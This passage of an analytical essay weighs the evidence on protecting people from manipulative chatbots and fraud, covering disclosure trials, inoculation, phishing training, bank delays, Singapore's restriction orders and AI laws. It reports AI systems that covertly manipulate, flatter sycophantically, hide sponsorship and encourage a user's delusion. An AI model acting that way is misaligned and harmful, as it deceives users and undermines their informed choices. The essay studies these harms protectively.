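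The disclosures may have reduced the chatbot's influence by more than 78%. Participants discussed topics they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer a second time, even if nothing has happened in between. If this accounted for 3 points of the rise in each group, the chatbot itself raised ratings by 12.3 points without the disclosures and 0.3 with them, a reduction of 98%. The study would have needed a third group talking to an honest chatbot to determine how much to subtract.

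However, the chatbot had instructions to back off when a participant resisted, so people who argued with it after seeing the notice may have faced a milder chatbot than people who saw no notice. A chatbot that answered doubts as skilfully as a romance fraudster might have regained some of the influence it lost.

The disclosures reduced trust in the chatbot more than they reduced the intention to act on its advice (d = 0.52 for intention, where d is the difference measured in standard deviations). On a seven-point scale, agreement that the chatbot had good intentions averaged 5.02 without the disclosures and 3.51 with them (d = 0.84). This pattern would be expected if some people keep relying on a source they distrust, but the question was whether they planned to act on "at least some" of the advice. A person could sensibly say yes after rejecting the manipulative parts and keeping the rest.

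At the end, Smith and colleagues told everyone about the chatbot's hidden aim and asked them to rate the advice again. People who were hearing this for the first time rated it less favourably than before, but still more favourably than those who had seen the disclosures during the chat (d = 0.34 to 0.51, depending on the question). The chatbot's claims may have still influenced people after they learned its aim, or the disclosures during the chat may have been more convincing because they pointed to particular sentences.

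The trial provides less evidence about people who are already suspicious. In interviews with 12 people before the main trial, an early version of the chatbot manipulated so blatantly that participants often noticed unaided, and then had little interest in the disclosures. Smith and colleagues made the chatbot subtler for the main trial, so its results mostly show what happens when people learn about manipulation they might have missed. The disclosures could still help people with vague doubts. One interviewee had "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and found that the tags made the manipulation more apparent.

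### Who would have left?

Everyone had to send at least seven messages, so people who saw the notice after the third reply had at least four more to send. The trial therefore can't show whether disclosure makes people leave, which may be the best response to a chatbot that is working against you.

Smith and colleagues worry that a tool like theirs could become a "protective honeypot", which warns people about manipulation but also reassures them that it is safe to stay. Suppose a woman loses $40 in a month to a chatbot's bad advice, then stops using it. A tool that prevented 78% of the harm would reduce her loss to $8.80 a month, but if she felt safe enough to stay for a year, she would lose about $106. Nobody knows whether people would behave like this, but a trial that let participants leave whenever they wanted could test this.

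The conversations offer some evidence about what people did after the notice, but less than it first appears, because the analysis includes messages sent before it. Smith and colleagues sorted all 1,927 messages from the disclosure group by how the user responded, and found no resistance in 40.5% of them. They take this as a sign that awareness did not always lead people to push back. If each person sent three messages before seeing the notice, those would make up 714 of the total, or 37%. The share of later messages without resistance could then be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the early messages showed resistance, to 64%, if all of them did. Counting the messages sent after the notice separately would give the actual share.

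The categories also don't separate reliance from resistance very well. The messages classed as showing no resistance include short refusals, such as "just declining". Smith and colleagues classed a user who asked the chatbot to name specific stocks or funds as regulating its behaviour, a form of resistance. That user may have been demanding a straight answer, but may also have been getting ready to invest.

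People confronted the chatbot about its motives in only 4.6% of messages and argued with the substance of its advice in 28.4%. Those who resisted less tended to shift their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.28), but this doesn't show that arguing back protected anyone, because people who were never going to agree with the chatbot had more reason to argue with it.

### Warnings without the manipulator's help

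Every tag in the trial came from the chatbot's own plan. Before writing each reply, the chatbot chose a tactic and an aim, which DISARM then displayed. A company that deliberately built a manipulative chatbot would be unlikely to share such plans with a tool that exposes them. A chatbot that learned to flatter people during training might have no written plan to share.

A tool for ordinary use would have to detect manipulation from the text alone. Smith and colleagues tried this with 100 replies and measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49). A language model barely agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11), so the team dropped the approach.

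Even a much better detector could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies are manipulative, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. In 1,000 replies, it would correctly flag 8 and wrongly flag about 50, so roughly six out of seven warnings would be wrong. Users would soon have good reason to ignore them. The trial measured the effect of accurate warnings in a single session, and its results may overstate the effect of warnings that are often wrong.

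### Warnings that changed little

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which warnings failed. Participants wrote short essays with an autocomplete tool whose suggestions favoured one side. In the first experiment, with 1,485 people, the tool moved attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions.

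In the second experiment, with 1,097 people, the researchers told some participants before they started writing that the tool was biased, and told others immediately after they finished. Both groups' views shifted no less than those of people who weren't told.

Labels saying that an AI wrote a message don't seem to make it less persuasive either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, told that it was a human policy expert, or given no label. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label, and the confidence interval rules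 out a reduction of more than about 2 points. Most participants noticed the AI label, since 94.6% of those shown it believed that an AI was the author.

But believing that an AI wrote something gives people little reason to reject it. The messages used evidence and expert opinion, which readers can find convincing whoever presents them. The word "expert" may also have made the AI seem more credible, reducing the distrust a plainer label might have caused.

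Advertising labels give people a better reason to be wary, because they reveal that somebody is paying. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page that ranked these books higher, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them. When the researchers also warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and labeled each of those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one.

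The drop of 5.7 points was not statistically significant. Judging by the published standard errors, the results are consistent with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a slight rise. Even a 12-point drop would have left sponsored books far more popular than they were on the search page.

Choosing a sponsored book may also have been reasonable. The researchers picked those books at random, so on average they were as good as the others. A reader who liked the description lost nothing by ignoring the label, so *L* in the condition for continuing was close to zero. The result doesn't show that people would ignore a similar label on a harmful investment.

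Many people don't seem to have connected the labels with manipulation. After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the chatbot had favoured. People who had seen the labels had an average accuracy score of only 35.1%, even though the labels had marked the favoured books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may not have thought of sponsorship as a sign of bias.

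Participants could then keep their book or swap it for $1, and roughly a third kept it. When the researchers revealed how the chatbot had promoted the sponsored books and let people choose again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points. It fell just as much among people who had seen the warning and labels from the start, so they had learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels. Still, most people who had kept their book the first time kept it again.

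A chatbot told to hide its intentions persuaded fewer people than one that promoted books openly. When the chatbot was subtle and sponsored books had no labels, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 55.5% when the sales pitch was open and the books were labeled. A rule that requires labels on sponsored products but doesn't limit the sales pitch could therefore leave buyers more exposed than a ban on the pitch would.

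### Why some warnings worked

| Trial | What people learned | When they learned it | Difference it made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | The tactic and hidden aim behind each manipulative reply | After the third reply, then throughout the chat | 12 points less belief shift |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | That the writing tool was biased | Before or after writing | None found |
| Gallegos and colleagues | That an AI wrote the message | With the message | Almost none |
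| Salvi and colleagues | Which books the chatbot was promoting | Before and during the chat | 5.7 points fewer sponsored choices, not significant |

These trials differ in too many ways to explain their results from the table alone. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it tested more than one kind of disclosure with the same chatbot. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points after a conversation without a label and 13.1 points after one with a label identifying the chatbot as an AI. The study was precise enough to rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction, and 97.8% of people remembered the label. But telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them did reduce its influence, so knowing a source's intent seems to matter more than knowing that it is a machine.

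A warning may work without naming particular tactics. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general statement that AI models can sound confident and persuasive but "aren't always accurate or balanced". The statement helped people resist persuasion in two studies, one using GPT-4.1 to discuss housing policy and the other using the newer Grok 4.5. It needs no detector, so it would be much easier to provide than DISARM's tags, but people can't learn from it whether the chatbot they are using has a hidden aim.

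If a general warning can work in a conversation, the failure of the warnings about the writing tool needs another explanation. Perhaps people who learn that a chatbot is biased can discount its argument, but find it harder to discount an argument they wrote themselves. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may have adjusted their attitudes to fit their essays, or that writing made one side's points come to mind more easily. The students in the large dissonance replication also moved towards the position they had argued for.

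Timing could also matter. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings have to appear alongside the biased suggestions, as DISARM's tags did. But Smith and colleagues tested those tags together with a tutorial, explanations and repeated reminders, so their results don't isolate the effect of timing. A better test would give every participant the same chatbot and randomly vary both when the warning appears and whether it names the tactic. If a detailed warning at the start worked as well as tags throughout, timing would not explain the difference.

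None of the trials in the table varied who gave the warning. DISARM's notice came from the chat window rather than from the chatbot. This may have helped, because people can feel more pressure to follow advice when the adviser discloses their own conflict of interest. A chatbot that announced its own bias might also gain trust by seeming honest, as ChatGPT apparently did when it "confessed" to Eugene Torres.

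### Forewarning and inoculation

Forewarning tells people that an attempt to persuade them is coming. Inoculation also gives them practice, usually by showing them a weak version of an argument and how to refute it. Smith and colleagues report that a 2010 meta-analysis of inoculation experiments by John Banas and Stephen Rains found average effects of about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. At the upper end, the average inoculated person resists better than about two-thirds of people without the training. DISARM's effect of 0.50 was slightly larger.

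Banas and Rains found that practice against one set of arguments protected people about as well against new arguments as against the ones they had practiced on. This is encouraging because chatbots can produce a new argument whenever the last one fails. Making people feel more threatened did not significantly increase their resistance, so more frightening warnings may add little. Protection was as strong after a moderate delay as immediately after the practice, but it weakened after about two weeks.

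Later experiments suggest that inoculation can last longer if something reminds people of it. *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2021) reports that people who had the training rated fake news as less reliable for at least three months when the researchers tested them regularly. Without regular tests, the effect faded and was no longer significant after two months. The tests seem to have worked as practice. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises a study of deliberate boosters, which had more mixed results. A booster designed to strengthen memory preserved the full effect of video training for 30 days, but the boosters' advantage was not statistically significant for training by text or a game.

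Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes an analysis of 33 experiments with more than 37,000 people, in which training made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious of news in general. This contradicts an earlier re-analysis of eight inoculation experiments, which raised the concern that training could make people distrust everything, including honest advice.

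In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned how language models work by playing the part of one in training. Afterwards, AI persuaded them less often, whether its purpose was ethical or unethical. They had become harder to persuade without becoming better at telling good advice from bad. Someone with this training might resist a chatbot selling a useless supplement, but also one urging them to see a doctor. Neither participants' trust in AI nor their own ratings of how well they understood it explained the change.

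News experiments also omit most of what makes it hard to leave a source, since readers lose nothing by rejecting a false headline. Jean Booth would have lost a great deal by leaving Donnie. Inoculation might have helped her more before she met him.

### Phishing training

Workplaces have tested training on a much larger scale than psychologists have, and with weaker results. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) followed more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation through eight months of simulated phishing emails. Four groups saw training material whenever they clicked a link in one of these emails, while a fifth saw only an error page.

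The trained groups' average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower, or about 17 fewer clicks for every 1,000 emails. After adjusting for differences such as which emails people received, Ho and colleagues estimated a 9.5% reduction in the odds of clicking. The choice of email mattered far more, as fewer than 2% of people clicked on one about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

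The effect was small partly because few people received much training. Only those who clicked saw the material, and in a typical exercise about 90% of employees did not click. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. With static training pages, people who completed more sessions were more likely to click later, but this doesn't prove that the pages caused the increase, since people got a session only by clicking.

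Employees also had to take a security course every year, but Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently they had taken it and how often they clicked. People who had finished the course in the past month failed about as often as people who were more than a year out of date. Other studies they describe found that security quiz scores rise after training but return to their old level within four or five months, or within one month in one case.

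Reminding people of a danger may help as much as training them. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Lain and colleagues in which embedded training slightly reduced later failures, but no more than emails that only warned people of the consequences of failing again. In an earlier, larger study by the same group, trained employees did worse than those who received no training. If most of the benefit comes from having the danger in mind, a short warning at the right moment could help more than an annual course.

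Phishing tests mainly concern people who don't become suspicious in time. Better training might help these people notice the danger, but it would do little for those who notice it and click anyway, such as people who trust their antivirus software to protect them.

### Warnings from banks

A bank can warn its customers at the moment of payment, when a reminder should be most useful. The bank is also a third party, so a customer who follows the warning doesn't have to accuse anybody face to face.

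Specific warnings are harder to give because the bank often relies on what the customer says the payment is for, and many romance fraud victims mislead their banks. If a victim says she is paying a builder, a warning about dishonest builders will seem irrelevant to her and might reassure her that the bank has found nothing wrong.

The fraudster can also reach the customer before the bank does and coach them to lie to it. This inoculates the victim against the bank's warning, because the victim hears a weak version of the bank's argument along with a reason to reject it. The warning may then make the fraudster look better informed. Banks could try to reverse this by telling customers early that fraudsters will coach them to lie. A victim who was later coached to lie would have a specific reason to doubt the fraudster.

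Britain's financial regulator reviewed only successful frauds, so banks would have to measure the effect of their warnings themselves. They could randomly vary the wording and count how many payments customers later report as fraud. If 2% of payments that triggered the standard warning turned out to be fraudulent, a bank would need about 11,000 payments in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%. It would also have to follow the customers for months, since a victim who cancels one payment may send the money another way.

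## Protections that work when the user carries on

A bank's warning leaves the decision to the customer, so it may not help a customer coached by a fraudster to ignore it. Other protections work whatever the customer believes, because someone else can stop the payment or has to bear the loss. More of the evidence about these protections comes from fraud than from AI.

### Delaying the payment

British banks normally have to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, they have been able to take up to four business days if they suspect fraud. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), a bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the customer has been dishonest, and an unusual payment is not enough by itself. The bank must tell the customer why it is holding the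 money and cover any interest or late fees the delay causes. It can use the time only to find out whether the payment should go ahead.

A delay should help most when the fraudster rushes the victim, as with the prize-draw victim who thought more time would have stopped the payment. A four-day delay helps less in a romance fraud, where the offender may have spent months building trust and can use the extra time to coach the victim. The rule also gives banks no new right to refuse a payment. Some firms told the Financial Conduct Authority that if they did refuse, a customer who trusted the fraudster might pay through another bank.

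The regulator expects banks to record how long each delay lasts and whether they eventually make the payment. Those records could show how many payments the delays stopped, but not how many of those payments were fraudulent.

### Holds and trusted contacts

FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, lets a firm hold a withdrawal or trade if it reasonably believes someone is exploiting a customer aged 65 or over, or a younger adult whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. The first hold lasts up to 15 business days. The firm can add 10 days if its own review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has reported the case to a state authority or a court. The longest hold is therefore 55 business days, or about 11 weeks.

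FINRA also requires firms to make a reasonable effort to get the name of a trusted contact, whom the firm can call if it is worried about the customer. The contact cannot trade or withdraw money. Because customers usually name someone before a fraudster is involved, this can get around the secrecy that was common among the prize-draw victims. But customers can decline to name anyone, and firms do not have to use their power to hold a payment. Members of Singapore's compulsory retirement savings scheme can similarly appoint up to two people to receive copies of notifications about important transactions, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026).

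US states gave financial firms similar powers at different times, so researchers can compare states with and without these powers. Bruce Carlin, Tarik Umar and Hanyi Yi found that suspected cases of elder financial exploitation fell modestly where firms had them. Suspected cases are an imperfect measure because they depend on what firms notice and report.

### Making banks share the loss

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people who are tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, so both lose money when a fraud succeeds.

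Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower in the first year under the rules than in 2023. The biggest falls were at firms that had had the most fraud, which suggests the new incentive was partly responsible. But the rules applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The law on payment delays also took effect in the same month as the rules, and the evaluation did not cover it, so delays could account for some of the fall. Long-running scams may also be missing from the figures, because many victims had not yet realised they had lost money.

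Refunds could make people careless, but Frontier Economics found no evidence that changes in consumer behaviour had affected fraud levels. This is a weak test, since only 24% of consumers knew about the refund policy. Banks can refuse a claim if the customer ignored warnings or was otherwise careless, but only 3% of claims failed for this reason (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). Many people who paid despite their doubts may therefore have got their money back, although a bank usually can't tell what a customer privately suspected.

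### Singapore's restriction orders

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, which took effect on 1 July 2025, goes furthest by letting police restrict people's use of their own bank accounts. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), a police officer can issue a restriction order if there is reason to believe that someone will send money to a scammer, or withdraw or borrow money for one, and that the order is necessary to protect that person. Banks then block the person's transfers, cash machine withdrawals and credit.

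In *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, Sun (2025) gave parliament the government's reasons for the bill. Victims had sent the money themselves in 86% of the scams reported in the first nine months of 2024, and these cases accounted for 94% of losses. Neither the police nor the banks had legal power to stop victims who refused to believe they were being scammed.

The law requires police to try other options first, such as a joint account that a trusted sibling can monitor. An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it five times, for a maximum of 180 days. The person under the order can apply for money for living expenses and bills, and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police.

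Sun expected police to issue five to ten orders a month, or about 38 to 75 by mid-February 2026. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) reports only 12. Such cases may be rarer than the government thought, or the prospect of an order may make people more willing to accept help. Police did not track how often persuasion succeeded before the law, so there is no baseline for comparison.

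Nine of the 12 orders were still running in mid-February. Police had lifted one because the person was no longer at risk, and two had reached the legal maximum. The Singapore Police Force reported that Singapore's scam losses fell by about S$90 million in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, but so few orders are unlikely to explain much of the drop.

### The first order, from report to release

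In 2022, a Singaporean woman met someone on TikTok who claimed to be Elon Musk and said he needed her help to save his business. The Star's *Elon Musk ‘needed’ her to save his business* (2026) describes how the scammers used AI to impersonate Musk on video calls, usually in the middle of the night. She sent them about S$600,000 over three years. Mothership's *S'pore woman, 75, thought she was speaking to Elon Musk* (2026) reports transfers of S$1,000 to S$5,000. If none was larger, she must have made at least 120 of them.

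In April 2025 she tried to send S$67,000, which raised an alarm at Standard Chartered Bank, and the police contacted her daughters. She refused to believe them or the police, and kept trying to send money from her own and her family's accounts. The police could not block her accounts until the Act took effect in July. They issued the first restriction order on 10 July.

The order did not cover her home, so she contacted an estate agent to sell it. When her husband refused, she told him she wanted a divorce after 50 years of marriage. In late 2025, doctors diagnosed her with psychosis. The police extended the order five times, the maximum allowed, and it ended on 5 January 2026, its 180th day. Her daughters have since used a lasting power of attorney, a legal document that lets them manage her finances.

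She never accepted that it was a scam, and in March 2026 her daughters said she was still talking to "Musk". But the order gave the family time to arrange longer-lasting protection and kept money available for her husband's heart surgery. Someone with no family to help could have started paying again the day after the order ended.

The Star also interviewed a man in his 70s, whom it called Charlie, who had put S$8,000 into a fake trading app. An officer spent more than two weeks trying to convince him it was a scam before the police issued an order in November 2025. Charlie still believed in the app, which showed S$80,000 in profits. He changed his mind in January, when he tried to withdraw the money and couldn't. The order gave him time to discover the fraud while he could not easily send more money.

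Both believed the scammers, so neither was relying on someone they suspected. But the conditions for an order concern what a person is likely to do with their money, so police could also use one to protect someone like Jean Booth, who paid while she had doubts.

### Whose decision is it?

Some people object that adults should be free to spend their own money, even foolishly. In *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa*, Poa, a member of Singapore's parliament, supported giving families more time to persuade victims but proposed letting people opt out of an order. To opt out, they would have to appear in person, attend counselling and wait 30 days. She also feared that an order could drive someone emotionally attached to a scammer to desperation.

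Sun replied that orders are a temporary last resort, and that people who keep paying after the maximum period are responsible for doing so. The two cases suggest the longer period can matter. With an opt-out, the woman could have resumed paying in August, before her diagnosis, and Charlie could have done so in December, before he discovered the fraud. Counselling might have changed their minds sooner, but weeks of persuasion had already failed.

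The review process is a less convincing defence of the orders. A senior police officer approves each order, appeals go to the head of the same force, and the order stays in place during an appeal. The orders are also blunt. Ten of the first 12 people placed under them had to ask the police for money for daily expenses. The Ministry of Home Affairs has decided not to prioritise partial restrictions, such as a spending limit, because banks would need to make major changes to their systems. Orders can also freeze joint accounts, which affects people who have done nothing risky.

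The autonomy objection is strongest when the person isn't deceived. One of Monica Whitty's interviewees knew that he had been writing to a male criminal and said he would still pay for the relationship to continue. If he could afford it, an order would override his judgment of what the relationship was worth without correcting any false belief. The government could still argue that his payments would harm others by supporting a criminal. In the Musk case, the savings also belonged to a husband who needed surgery.

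People can avoid this conflict by restricting themselves in advance. Singapore's banks offer Money Lock, which lets customers set aside money that nobody can transfer digitally. Money Lock only helps people who use it before they want to pay a scammer.

Another option is to act against the scammer's accounts instead of the victim's. In *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, Goh (2026) proposed letting police order companies to disable accounts that the police suspect scammers are using or will use. This leaves victims free to use their own money, though mistakes could harm innocent account holders.

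### Limits on AI providers

AI laws mostly restrict the provider too. Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems whose subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

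Under the Act's preamble, a technique can count as manipulative even if people are aware of it, as long as it still deceives them or they can't resist it. A provider therefore can't avoid the ban just by showing that users recognised the trick. But the ban covers only significant harm, so it probably doesn't apply to a companion app that uses guilt to keep someone chatting for another few minutes.

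New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires companies to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human, while California requires similar reminders for users known to be minors. These reminders may do little about manipulation, since labels identifying a message as AI-generated have barely reduced its influence. An early version of California's bill would have required companies to take steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement.

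China's internet regulator proposed stricter rules in December 2025. Its draft would ban emotional manipulation by human-like chatbots, require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and prevent companion services from obstructing users who want to leave. A person would have to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide. Companies would also have to encourage elderly users to name an emergency contact, much as American brokers ask clients to name a trusted contact.

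It will take time to learn whether such rules work. Companies covered by California's law must send their first annual reports in July 2027, but these will cover suicide prevention and won't show whether manipulation has fallen. Researchers could get a more direct answer by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' test of how companion apps respond to a goodbye. They could run it before and after a rule takes effect, then compare the change with the change in places without the rule.

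### Testing before release

A company can also check a model for manipulation before releasing it, but these checks can fail. Before OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, automated tests and small user trials gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It had relied partly on approval from users, who often enjoy flattery.

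Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to assessing the risk of harmful manipulation from their most advanced models. The code focuses on manipulation of large populations and of people making high-stakes decisions, so a test based on it could miss a chatbot that gradually makes a lonely user dependent.

A useful test for manipulation would have to measure what people believe and do after talking to the model, preferably over several weeks. Counting manipulative phrases would not be enough. In Google DeepMind's study, telling the model to manipulate people made such tactics much more common but hardly changed its effect on policy opinions. The test would also need a comparison with an honest model, because good advice changes people's decisions too.

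### Help with leaving

Making it easier to leave lowers *C* in the condition for continuing. The woman who put up with a loss of $12 a month did so because moving her notes would have cost her $15. If an export tool cut that cost to $5, she would do better to leave.

European data protection law already gives people the right to receive much of the data they have provided to a company in a format that another service can read. That data doesn't necessarily include what the company has inferred about them, and the right can't transfer a companion's personality, so it would do little for users who were attached to GPT-4o as a friend.

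When a user continues the same conversation with another chatbot, the problem can continue too. In August 2025, *The New York Times* reported that Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, had spent three weeks believing that he and ChatGPT had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. He finally described the theory to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false, and this helped him see through the delusion. But when the reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude parts of the original conversation to continue, both encouraged the delusion much as ChatGPT had. Brooks seems to have benefited from starting a new conversation as well as from using another company's product.

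A second AI adviser is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose half of a man's business plans are good, and a chatbot approves 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. Its approval raises the chance that a plan is good from 50% to 60%. Approval from a second, equally accurate chatbot would raise it to 69% if the two chatbots' mistakes were unrelated. If the second always agreed with the first, the chance would stay at 60%, though the man might feel more confident.

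Different chatbots often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared many language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A user who consults a second chatbot can add to the problem by giving it the same one-sided account. A human adviser can ask other people what happened, but one employed by the chatbot's provider may share the provider's interest in keeping the customer.

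### What carries over from payments to advice

A bank transfer happens at a known time, for a known amount, through a company that can stop it, whereas reliance on advice is often spread over many small acts. If following a chatbot's suggestions costs someone $3 a day, no single day's loss would justify stepping in, but the total comes to $1,095 over a year. Payments can have this problem too. In the Musk case, the alarm that led to the order came only after years of smaller transfers.

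Some advice leads to one important act that somebody could delay. A bank can hold a transfer whether a person or a chatbot suggested it. A messaging app could offer a short delay before sending a partner a message that a chatbot drafted, which might have helped the Claude users who immediately regretted sending such messages. An AI agent that can spend money could be required to wait until the user confirms any large purchase or a trusted contact sees it.

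Trusted contacts could help with conversations too, but would intrude more on privacy. A bank can alert a daughter to an unusual payment without revealing much about her mother's life, whereas an alert about a chatbot could expose thoughts the mother had shared with nobody else. The company sending the alert would also run the chatbot under suspicion, and if it profits from long conversations, it has a reason to overlook warning signs.

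Restriction orders transfer least well to chatbots. The Singapore police can often show that an account belongs to a scammer, but even trained raters seldom agreed on how manipulative a chatbot had been. Blocking someone's access to a chatbot on such uncertain evidence would be hard to justify. Requiring the chatbot to accept a goodbye needs much less evidence, because the user loses little if the rule proves unnecessary.

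Refunds work best when there is a clear loss to repay. A company could refund a product that its chatbot had promoted without disclosing the sponsorship. It would be much harder to decide what the company owed someone who had followed the chatbot's advice for months and lost touch with their family.
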